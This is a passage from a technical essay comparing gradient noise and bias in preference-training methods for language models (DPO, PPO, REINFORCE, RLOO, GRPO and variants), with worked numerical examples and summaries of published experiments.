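DPO came last on summaries, a point behind PPO. On dialogue it beat PPO by about 10 points with Pythia and 30 with Llama, and beat REINFORCE by 1.1 and 6.6 points. The 1.1-point lead means little, since a win rate from 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even before counting differences between training runs. The same goes for RLOO's 0.3-point lead over DPO with Llama and two responses per prompt. With four responses, RLOO beat DPO in every comparison.

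The 30-point gap between DPO and PPO probably doesn't measure either method fairly. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote dialogue responses averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Responses that short suggest that the PPO run went wrong, and other researchers have got much better results from PPO after more tuning.

The results for RLOO also count somewhat against the claim that variance hardly matters. RLOO has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE and a better baseline, and with two responses per prompt it gained 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points. Some of the gain may come from the additional responses rather than the baseline. Still, the table suggests that reducing variance helped when it introduced no bias.

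### What the lambda test measures

The $\lambda$ test compares the rewards of training runs that used different values of $\lambda$, so it measures gradient variance only indirectly. Lowering $\lambda$ is meant to reduce noise, but it also makes training rely more on the value function's predictions. At $\lambda=0$, the reward model's score directly enters only the last token's advantage, and every earlier token's advantage depends on the difference between two successive predictions. If those predictions are poor, lowering $\lambda$ will lower the reward whether or not the gradients were noisy.

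Even $\lambda=0.95$ is fairly low for text. In a 60-token response, it gives the final score a weight of $0.95^{59}$, or about 5 per cent, in the first token's advantage. And $\lambda=1$ still reduces variance, because the value function supplies a baseline. The test therefore supports the narrower claim that, in this setting, relying on biased predictions to lower variance further did more harm than good.

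Batch size also matters. The Llama runs of Ahmadian and colleagues used 2,048 responses per step, which makes the standard deviation of the gradient about 45 times smaller than for a single response. Noise might have been harmless in these runs because averaging had already removed most of it.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied batch size and reliance on the value function together. They compared GRPO with three versions of PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. A fixed $\lambda$ gives the final reward less weight as responses get longer, so they adjusted $\lambda$ to the response length. In the PPO version that relied most on the value function's predictions, the first token of a long response took almost none of its advantage from the full reward. It took at least 14 per cent in one of the other versions and at least 51 per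 cent in the other.

On maths problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. From 1,024 responses upwards, GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on predictions and tied with the other two. A larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias unchanged, so the biased methods lose their advantage as the batch grows. This is consistent with what Ahmadian and colleagues saw at 2,048 responses, and suggests that their ranking of $\lambda$ settings might have been different at 16. The value functions in the newer experiment received the reference answer and a worked solution, so PPO's lead in small batches may be larger than it would be with an ordinary value function.

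### Prompts whose responses all score alike

A strong starting model can also be strongly inclined towards the wrong answers. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt becomes very small when its likely responses all get nearly the same reward. If $V(x)$ is the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, then

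$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6L\,\gamma\,\big(\mathrm{SD}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses, $L$ is the length of a response and $\gamma$ bounds how strongly the logits react to the weights. The bound doesn't depend on whether the rewards are high or low. A prompt on which every likely response is equally bad therefore gives as little gradient as one on which every response is excellent. They show that the same happens under PPO.

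Three of the seven text-generation datasets tested with the small models GPT-2 and T5 had many prompts with low rewards and almost no spread. Reinforcement learning did little for those prompts, while supervised fine-tuning on good answers improved them. The Adam optimiser didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the share from a prompt with so little spread stays negligible. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output weren't enough either. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning did help. On some datasets, supervised training on good answers to just 1 per cent of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

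This problem comes from an expected gradient that is nearly zero, not from gradient noise. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume exact gradients and still find slow training. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power of $-1/3$, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives all the likely ones similar scores can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate model. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to GRPO. They spread the rewards within each group further apart while keeping their order and probability-weighted average, and report much more efficient training.

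Real training uses estimated gradients, and noise in those estimates does more harm when the signal is weak. A common measure of signal strength relative to noise is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the expected gradient divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) uses this ratio to study agents that act over many turns, and cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake (2008) in which policies learned better from a fixed number of trials when the ratio was higher.

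When the rewards for a prompt move closer together, the signal shrinks, and so does the noise that comes from differences between those rewards. But errors in the baseline don't shrink with them. Suppose all the differences become a hundred times smaller, so the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 1 to 0.01, while the value function used as the baseline is still wrong by 0.1. The signal falls by a factor of 100, but the noise falls only by a factor of about 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets about ten times worse. The noise from other prompts in the same batch doesn't shrink either.

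The signal-to-noise ratio gets worse as success gets rarer, even with a perfect baseline. Suppose a maths question has a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a single weight $z$ sets the success rate to $p=\sigma(z)$. With $p$ as the baseline, the true gradient is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$, every sampled response gives exactly the right gradient, 0.25. At $p=0.01$, the true gradient is about 0.01, but the standard deviation of an estimate from one response is about ten times as large, 0.1. It takes about 100 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and about 1,000 when the success rate is one in a thousand. For small $p$, the signal is roughly proportional to $p$ and the noise to $\sqrt p$.

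Fixed data could help here for a reason other than variance. A preference dataset can contain a correct answer written by a person or a stronger model, and DPO gives the pair containing it a weight of one half at the start of training, even if the policy would almost never produce that answer. But if the pairs come from the policy's own attempts, they can't include a correct answer to a question the policy always gets wrong.

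### Long reasoning and methods without a value function

Ahmadian and colleagues studied dialogue responses that were mostly under 100 words. Much of today's reinforcement learning for language models trains them to reason through thousands of tokens, with a single reward at the end for a correct answer or a passed test. Developers have largely followed the advice to drop the value function, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that REINFORCE-style methods such as RLOO are simpler than PPO and often match or outperform it for language models. But researchers who work on these methods still treat variance as a problem to manage.

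A common way to handle sampling noise is to generate more text. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which trains reasoning models to give shorter answers, says RLOO's gradient estimates can have high variance and addresses this by using batches of 128 and 16 responses per prompt. Training remained stable, which is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' view that the noise is manageable, although the additional responses require more computation.

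Generating more responses helps less when most of them provide no training signal. In a GRPO run that Xu and Ding monitored, each batch had 256 prompts with eight responses each. The share of responses in groups with identical rewards rose from roughly 60 per cent to over 80 per cent during training, so by the end fewer than 410 of the 2,048 responses contributed anything to the policy gradient. Some developers keep generating until a prompt has at least one correct and one incorrect response. This takes about 10 responses on average when 10 per cent of responses are correct, and about 100 when 1 per cent are.

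Xu and Ding's own method, Single-stream Policy Optimization, generates one response per prompt and uses a running estimate of the success rate on that prompt as its baseline. This baseline cut the variance of the advantages by nearly half compared with raw rewards. When they subtracted only the average reward of the batch instead, accuracy on a set of competition problems dropped sharply. This is stronger evidence than the $\lambda$ test that noise can matter, because this kind of baseline lowers variance without relying on biased predictions of the reward. However, the ablation used batches of only 256 responses, and accuracy might have dropped less with larger ones.

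The full method's advantage over GRPO was modest. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, its majority answer among 32 attempts was right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for GRPO. Individual attempts were almost equally accurate, at 56.0 per cent for the full method and 55.7 per cent for GRPO.

Other researchers look for a better baseline or try to get a useful signal from harder prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates the baseline from the policy's internal states, which avoids a separate value network. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to harder prompts, and in its experiments this produced at least one correct response for a larger share of prompts than GRPO or RLOO did. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) starts from the fact that a group of $G$ responses contains $Gp$ correct ones on average, where $p$ is the success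 rate. For a group of eight at a success rate of 1 per cent, that average is only 0.08. The method adds responses that the model has revised after reading a critique.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts. If a batch has $P$ prompts with $G$ responses each and uses RLOO's baseline, the mean squared error of its gradient is

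$$\frac{c_1}{P}+\frac{c_2}{PG}+\frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts, and the other two come from the randomness of the responses. With $PG$ held constant, larger groups give each response a better baseline but allow fewer prompts. The best group size is $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is 4 if $c_3$ is nine times $c_1$ and 16 if it is 225 times $c_1$. Gong and colleagues measured the error at several points in training on school maths problems and three synthetic reasoning tasks, and at some of them it depended heavily on the group size. Adjusting the size during training gave better models than any fixed size they tried. Their formula also implies a limit to what one can gain by not sampling from the model, because the first term would remain even if one could average over every possible response. DPO's batches have a similar error from the choice of prompts.

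Length is a further source of noise. REINFORCE multiplies the final reward by a sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ terms, one for each token. These terms are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add up. If none exceeds $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance for a response of $H$ tokens is at most $CH$. As Wei and colleagues point out, this upper bound grows in proportion to the length. They also derived an approximation for how closely the gradient from a batch of $B$ responses points in the right direction:

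$$\mathbb E[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\hat g_B$ is the estimate, $c$ is the cosine between the estimate's mean and $g$, and $\nu$ is the variance for one response divided by the squared length of that mean. If $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}032$, a batch of 64 gives a cosine of 0.125 between $\hat g_B$ and $g$, so the two are nearly perpendicular. A batch of 4,032 gives 0.71.

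GRPO's measured gradient noise was 4,032 on a simulated running robot with 200 actions per attempt, and 144 with five actions. These measurements are direct, but they come from small networks that learned control tasks from scratch, so they don't show how noisy the gradient of a pretrained language model is. The training results for language models fit the same pattern. For agents working in a computer terminal with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. Each configuration had only one training seed.

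Gradient estimates can have a poor signal-to-noise ratio even when the policy is good. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found that in a range of control systems, noise typically grows relative to the signal as the policy approaches an optimum, which can sometimes lead to collapse. Their systems are far simpler than a language model, but the result gives reason to doubt that strong initialisation is enough to keep sampling noise from being a problem.

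Overly large steps, as well as noise, can cause a collapse. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of training with right-or-wrong rewards, derives a critical step size that depends on response length and success rate. Training converges below this step size, and performance collapses above it. A better baseline may not prevent a collapse caused by steps that are too large.

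Developers of reasoning models are often limited by the computation needed to average out sampling noise. In Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, generating responses took about 80 per cent of GRPO's computing time. PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO did as well as PPO and needed 18 to 29 per cent less computation, because it had no value function to train.

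## The view that the noise is moved, not removed

DPO doesn't have to average out the randomness of newly generated responses, but its recorded pairs also came from random processes. A model sampled the responses, and a labeller who might have chosen differently on another day picked one from each pair. On a third view, fixed data keeps much of this randomness out of the updates only because it is already in the dataset. A policy with just two responses is enough to work out how much of the noise remains.

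### One prompt and two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 9. The policy and the reference model each give both responses a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The policy has a single weight $z$, the log-odds of A, so A's probability is $\sigma(z)$ and $z$ starts at 0. Because the two models agree at the start, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is zero. A positive gradient estimate makes A more likely.

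The derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to $z$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Plain REINFORCE multiplies this derivative by the reward of the sampled response, so the estimate is $10\times0.5=5$ half the time and $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$ the other half. The mean is 0.25 and the variance is $4.75^2\approx22.6$. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the reward makes the estimate $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for A and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$ for B, so the variance is zero. RLOO with two sampled responses gives 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, for a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625.

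For DPO, suppose a dataset has many prompts like this one, each with the pair (A, B) and one label. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half and the two derivatives differ by 1, so the estimate is +0.5 if the label favours A and −0.5 if it favours B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks A with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, so the mean is $0.5\times0.731-0.5\times0.269=0.231$ and the variance is 0.197. In online DPO, the policy generates two new responses for each prompt. Half the time they are the same, so the two derivatives cancel and the estimate is zero. This halves the mean to 0.116 and reduces the variance to 0.112.

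| Gradient estimate | Possible values | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 5, −4.5 | 0.25 | 22.6 | 0.05 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no noise |
| RLOO, two responses | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| DPO, recorded pair | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.52 |
| DPO, two fresh responses | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.35 |

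Comparing the variances alone is misleading because the objectives have different scales. Multiplying the DPO loss by ten would multiply its gradient variance by a hundred, and a learning rate ten times smaller would undo the change. Dividing the mean gradient by its standard deviation removes the scale. Online DPO has a lower variance than DPO on recorded pairs, but it also has a lower ratio, so it is noisier relative to its mean. Averaging $N$ independent estimates multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt N$, so plain REINFORCE needs 361 responses to reach a ratio of 1, while DPO needs about four recorded pairs or eight fresh ones.

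DPO is much less noisy than REINFORCE without a baseline, as Rafailov and colleagues argued, but it is noisier than a policy gradient with a good baseline. A baseline can bring the variance to exactly zero when the policy has only two responses, but one baseline usually can't equalise the estimates for three or more. RLOO estimates its baseline from a single other response and still has twice the ratio of DPO on recorded pairs.

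That comparison is unfair to DPO, however, because the policy gradients in the table use exact rewards. Suppose RLOO learned from the same random labels, with a reward of 1 for the response the labeller picks and 0 for the other. A pair of different responses would then give +0.5 with probability 0.731 and −0.5 otherwise, and a pair of identical responses would give 0. DPO on two fresh responses gives the same values, with the same mean and variance, so at this starting point the two methods are equally noisy when they use the same responses and labels.

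If the exact probability that a labeller prefers A replaced each random label, online DPO's estimate would be 0.231 for every pair of different responses and 0 for every tie, and its variance would fall from 0.112 to 0.013. Random labels therefore account for about 88 per cent of the variance and sampling for 12 per cent. A developer could remove the sampling part by generating new pairs until the two responses differ, which takes four responses on average instead of two and no additional labels.

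The exact shares in this example won't carry over to a real language model. Such a model seldom writes the same response twice, but it often writes two that are about equally good. Its gradient has billions of components rather than one, and fresh responses vary in many ways that the example leaves out.

### When there is little to choose between the responses

Label noise does more harm when the responses have similar rewards. If A's reward is 10 and B's is 9.9, a labeller picks A only 52.5 per cent of the time. DPO's estimate is still +0.5 or −0.5, but its mean is now 0.025, so DPO needs about 400 pairs to reach a ratio of 1. RLOO with exact rewards gives 0.05 or 0, and its ratio is still 1. Both methods learn more slowly from such prompts, much as Razin and colleagues found for low reward spread. But at the start of training, DPO gives a pair with a nearly random label the same weight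 as any other pair, so it does nothing to reduce the noise from that label.

This suggests that developers should leave such prompts out. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, developed a way to find them. If $p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)$ is the probability of preferring $y_i$ to $y_j$ according to the policy's implied rewards, their preference variance is

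$$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]=\mathrm{Var}_{y_i,y_j\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)\big].$$

It is zero when every comparison is an even bet and can't exceed 0.25. This is variance in the sense of spread, so a high value indicates a strong signal rather than a noisy estimate. They derive the bound

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x)\|\;\le\;8\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3},$$

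where $L$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the logits react to the weights. If the preference variance falls to an eighth, the bound halves.

The bound can't hold for ordinary DPO at the start of training, though. All implied rewards are then zero, so every comparison has a preference probability of one half and the preference variance is zero. The bound would make the gradient zero too, but in the worked example it averages 0.231. The bound fails here because the proof assumes both responses are drawn independently from the policy, with no label to decide which one training should favour. A further theorem replaces the implied rewards with scores from a separate reward model and adds error terms for the disagreement between the two, which can be large early in training.

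The experiments are better evidence for the idea. Guo and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and estimated the preference variance from the scores. They then trained separate models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest and a random half, pairing the best-scoring response to each prompt with the worst. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. With Mistral 7B and prompts from a public chatbot site, the length-adjusted win rates were 32.5 per cent for the top half, 29.1 for the random half and 28.2 for the bottom half. With Llama 3.1 8B and prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the rates were 36.2, 34.9 and 34.8.

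In another test, they used the labels that came with UltraFeedback and kept only the tenth of the prompts with the highest preference variance. The resulting model won 37.0 per cent of its comparisons, against 36.4 per cent for one trained on the whole dataset. The standard error is 1 to 2 points, so the two are about equal, though the first used far fewer labels. The test didn't include a model trained on a randomly chosen tenth, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped.

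### Freezing the labels

So far each gradient estimate has used a new label. Now suppose the file contains the pair (A, B) once, with a single label, and DPO trains on the whole file at every step. With a fixed starting point, gradient variance and run-to-run variance are then both zero. But there is a 27 per cent chance that the recorded label favours B, in which case every update goes in the wrong direction.

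Even a correct label doesn't lead to the right policy here. The best policy for these rewards has $z=1$ and produces A 73 per cent of the time. With a single label for A, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as $z$ grows, so training pushes A's probability towards 100 per cent until something stops it. A single label for B pushes A's probability towards zero.

More labels help. If nine labellers judge the pair independently, the majority is wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time. When $k$ of $n$ labels favour A, the DPO loss is lowest at

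$$\hat z=\log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

With six votes out of nine, for example, $\hat z=0.69$ and the policy produces A two thirds of the time. All nine labellers choose A in about 6 per cent of cases, and then the loss again has no minimum. For large $n$, the standard deviation of $\hat z$ from one set of labels to another is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}\approx\frac{2.26}{\sqrt n},\qquad p=0.731.$$

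With 100 labels the standard deviation is about 0.23, so A's probability typically ends up between 68 and 77 per cent. Ten thousand labels would reduce the standard deviation to 0.023.

This is estimator variance, and further training on the same file doesn't lower it. Going through the same 100 labels ten times brings $z$ closer to the value that best fits those labels, not to 1. If a labeller judged a new pair at every update, the updates would be noisy, but the errors of successive labels would partly cancel over the run. A hundred labels contain the same amount of information about A and B whether a developer collects them before or during training. The timing only affects whether their randomness appears as scatter between updates or as a fixed error in the dataset.

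### The same labels in a reward model

A separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. RLHF fits the reward model to the same labels and with the same loss as DPO, except that DPO has $\beta h_{\pi_\theta}$ in place of the reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the two methods as two-stage and one-stage versions of the same estimation problem.

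In the worked example, both methods produce the same policy. If six of nine labels favour A, the fitted reward model scores A higher than B by $\log2\approx0.69$. The best policy for that reward model gives A odds of $e^{0.69}=2$ to 1, so it produces A two thirds of the time, as the DPO policy does. If five of the nine labels favour B, both policies produce B more often than A.

In reinforcement learning, the error may not show up as variance. A fitted reward model always gives the same response the same score, so a policy gradient with a perfect baseline would have no variance even if the reward model ranked the two responses in the wrong order. Every update would then push the policy towards B. A developer therefore can't tell from the zero in the table whether the reward is right.

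With real models, the two routes can give different results because the reward model and the policy are different networks, and each may use labels on other prompts to correct a mistake on a given prompt. Sample-complexity theorems compare how many labels the two routes need. But if a large share of the labels is consistently wrong, sampling more responses from the policy won't reveal it.

### Reducing estimator variance with more responses

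Ye and colleagues propose variance-reduced preference optimization, a way to lower estimator variance without collecting more labels. It addresses variation in which responses are in the dataset, not in how people labelled them. The reference model is usually available, so a developer can generate as many additional responses as the budget allows. A second preference model then supplies approximate labels for these responses.

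This auxiliary model learns from the existing labels and is more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\ell(y_1,y_2,u;\theta)$ be the ordinary loss on a pair with label $u$, and let $p_\eta$ be the auxiliary model's distribution over labels. For each recorded pair with label $Z$, the modified loss is

$$\ell(y_1,y_2,Z;\theta)\;-\;\mathbb E_{u\sim p_\eta}\,\ell(y_1,y_2,u;\theta)\;+\;\mathbb E_{y_1',y_2'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb E_{u\sim p_\eta}\,\ell(y_1',y_2',u;\theta).$$

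The correction subtracts the auxiliary model's estimate of the loss on the recorded pair and adds its estimate for a typical pair from the reference model. If the recorded responses came from the reference model, the two estimates cancel on average. For an unusual pair they don't cancel, and the correction offsets the pair's influence.

This matters, for example, when people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can represent this cycle, and the closest a Bradley-Terry model can come is to give all three the same reward. But if a dataset contains mostly comparisons of A with B, the fitted rewards will favour A. New pairs from the reference model would include the other comparisons in the right proportions, and an auxiliary model that can represent the cycle would label them to match it.

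Ye and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance of the fitted weights when the reward or preference model can't represent people's preferences, provided that the dataset is large and the auxiliary model is accurate. When the model can represent them, the correction gives no gain on large datasets, because the best-fitting weights then predict the right probability for every pair, so it doesn't matter on average which pairs were drawn. The Bradley-Terry model is correct in the worked example, so a single label would still be wrong 27 per cent of the time with the correction.

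They tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where noise-tolerant methods had previously worked best when they assumed that one label in ten was flipped. A GPT model judged responses sampled at five temperatures. It preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 78 to 81 per cent of comparisons, and to those of Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, in 53 to 64 per cent. The new method used a hinge loss instead of DPO's usual loss, but this doesn't explain the gain, since DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO. The advantage was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the available reference model wasn't the one that had produced the pairs.

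Win rates don't measure estimator variance directly. Measuring it would take several datasets from the same source, with one policy trained on each. The auxiliary model could also improve the policy by being more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model and labelling additional responses. Whatever the cause, the method improved on DPO by generating more text. Because the text comes from the frozen reference model, the developer can generate it before training begins.

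### Reasoning traces

Models that reason before they answer add another source of randomness to the dataset. Such a model writes a reasoning trace $r$ and then an answer $y$, and people or reward models often judge only the answer. DPO should therefore compare the total probabilities of the two answers, each summed over every trace that could lead to it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_r\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x).$$

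There are too many traces to sum over, so developers use the single trace the model happened to write. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* that this makes DPO's gradients noisy, because the same answer with a different trace could give a very different gradient.

Their method, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), adds a set of pairs that the model generated with reasoning turned off. It combines the gradient $g_t$ from pairs with traces and the gradient $g_e$ from pairs without them:

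$$g_c=\alpha g_t+(1-\alpha)g_e,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The trace-free gradient doesn't depend on any sampled trace, so mixing it in multiplies the variance due to traces by $\alpha^2$, which is a quarter for an equal mixture. It also introduces bias, because a model may answer differently when it doesn't reason first. Zhu, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the $\alpha$ that minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. With that $\alpha$, the mixture's mean squared error is no higher than that of either gradient alone.

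The gradient with the lowest mean squared error isn't always the best one for training. In the paper's convergence bound, the error that remains after many steps is the squared bias plus $\eta L$ times the variance, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes. Minimizing this error is the same as minimizing the mean squared error when $\eta L=1$. A smaller learning rate averages the noise over more steps but doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose that $g_t$ has a variance of 9 and no bias, and $g_e$ has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. The mean squared error is lowest when the weight on $g_t$ is $\alpha=0.1$, but at $\eta L=0.1$ the bound is lowest when $\alpha$ is about 0.53. DPO's learning rates are usually very low, which may favour keeping more of the noisy gradient.

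To test BVPO, they had three DeepSeek-R1 models write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored the answers without the reasoning traces, and the best and worst responses became the preference pair. Each row below gives the percentage win rates of models trained with DPO and BVPO, with reasoning turned on. The second column shows how many times more the log-probability of a response varied with reasoning than without.

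| Model | Variance ratio | AlpacaEval 2, DPO → BVPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.17 | 18.3 → 26.1 | 19.1 → 24.2 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.68 | 6.4 → 8.6 | 5.1 → 8.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 48.9 → 50.6 | 68.7 → 71.5 |

Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. On both tests, the more a model's log-probabilities varied, the more it gained. This would be expected if trace noise were the problem, but three models with such different starting scores can't establish that. With reasoning turned off, the 7B model scored 6.8 points higher on Arena-Hard with BVPO than with DPO. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher with BVPO.

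However, the variance ratio describes log-probabilities, not gradients. BVPO also trains on a second set of pairs, which have no reasoning traces, and its main results don't include a model trained on those pairs alone. Some of the gain could come from the extra data, especially with reasoning turned off, since the trace-free pairs resemble that setting.

The traces in this experiment came from the reference model before training. Once a trace is in the dataset, DPO computes its gradient exactly, and every pass through the data uses the same trace. The noise therefore comes from which traces entered the dataset, just as it comes from the single label in the worked example. Recording several traces for each answer would also reduce it.

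### Models whose likelihoods are themselves estimates

For some models, DPO's gradient is random even on a recorded pair. Masked diffusion language models start with every token of a response hidden and fill the tokens in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. The response's probability is therefore not a simple product of token probabilities, so developers have to estimate the log-probability that DPO needs. They hide a random share of the response's tokens, measure how well the model predicts them, and average over several draws. This estimates a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound.

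Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, applied DPO to a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They split the variance of the loss on a batch of $m$ pairs into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal L}\big]=\frac1m\big(V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{pref}}\big).$$

$V_{\text{data}}$ comes from the choice of preference pairs, and every preference method has it. $V_{\text{pref}}$ comes from estimating the likelihoods and is absent from DPO on ordinary language models. Lanchantin and colleagues' description of DPO as noise-free therefore doesn't extend to diffusion models.

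The noise also biases the loss. The score inside $\sigma$ combines four estimates, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the two responses. Suppose the true score is 0 but the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The correct loss, $-\log\sigma(0)$, is 0.69, but the average estimated loss is 1.13, because an estimate of −2 raises the loss more than an estimate of 2 lowers it. More accurate score estimates reduce both the bias and the variance, whereas a larger batch reduces only the variance.

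Zhu, Wang and colleagues make the scores more accurate in three ways. They use eight random draws per estimate instead of one. They choose a new masking level for every draw, rather than hiding different tokens at the same level. They also hide the same tokens for the policy and the reference model. Sharing the draws helps because DPO needs only the difference between the two estimates. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, that standard deviation is about 0.7. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the errors cancel completely.

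They measured gradient variance as well as the quality of the finished models:

| Draws per estimate | Same draws for both models | Variance of score | Gradient variance from estimation | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
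| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Going from one draw to eight cut the gradient variance by a factor of eight and raised accuracy on school maths by 3.2 points. That was most of the total gain of 4.7 points over the model's score of 78.6 before preference training. The masking levels also mattered. With four draws at a single level, the gradient variance was 4.7 instead of 2.5 and the maths score was 81.4 instead of 82.8.

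Separate draws for the two models made the score about a thousand times more variable, but the gradient only about four times more variable. In DPO's gradient, the score affects only the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so even a very wrong score has a limited effect. The model trained with separate draws solved about seven fewer of the 164 coding problems and did slightly worse on maths, but it had the best Arena-Hard result of all the configurations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that separate draws expose the model to more varied data.

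That configuration also had nearly as much gradient variance as the one with a single shared draw, yet it did better on eight of the nine benchmarks. Additional draws may therefore help for reasons other than lower gradient variance. They also make preference training take about eight times as much compute, though it still used less than 0.5 per cent of the compute that pretraining did.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, extended these techniques to feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs up or down. The policy and the reference model still share their draws, so part of the error cancels within each response's score. But there is no second response to the same prompt for comparison, so the method needs a baseline even though it trains on fixed data and generates no responses. Jindal and colleagues subtract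 the batch's average score, and prove that no other constant for the batch gives the centred scores a lower variance. A model judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one, with adjusted win rates of 65.9 and 62.3 per cent on two datasets. These figures measure the benefit of the whole method, not of the baseline or the shared draws alone.

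## When offline training reaches the same policy

The earlier arguments concern noise, but on a fourth view the main problem with fixed data is bias. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the recorded pairs, so a response that appears in no pair can become far more likely without changing the loss. If the policy generated its own training responses, that response would soon turn up and get a score.

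One more response is enough to show this in the worked example. A still has reward 10 and B reward 9, with $\beta=1$, and the new response C has reward 0. The reference model produces A and B 49 per cent of the time each and C 2 per cent of the time. Every pair in the dataset compares A with B, and there are so many labels that their noise no longer matters. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. All of these policies do so:

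| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C as likely as before training | 72% | 26% | 2% | 9.5 |
| C much more likely | 18% | 7% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Best policy for these rewards | 73% | 27% | 0.0001% | 9.7 |

C reaches 75 per cent if training lowers the log-probability of A by 1 and that of B by 2. The gap between A and B is then exactly right, but the probability they lose goes to C. Several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would leave C at 1.8 per cent. But in a language model all responses share the same weights, so an update based on A and B also moves C, and the loss doesn't correct this.

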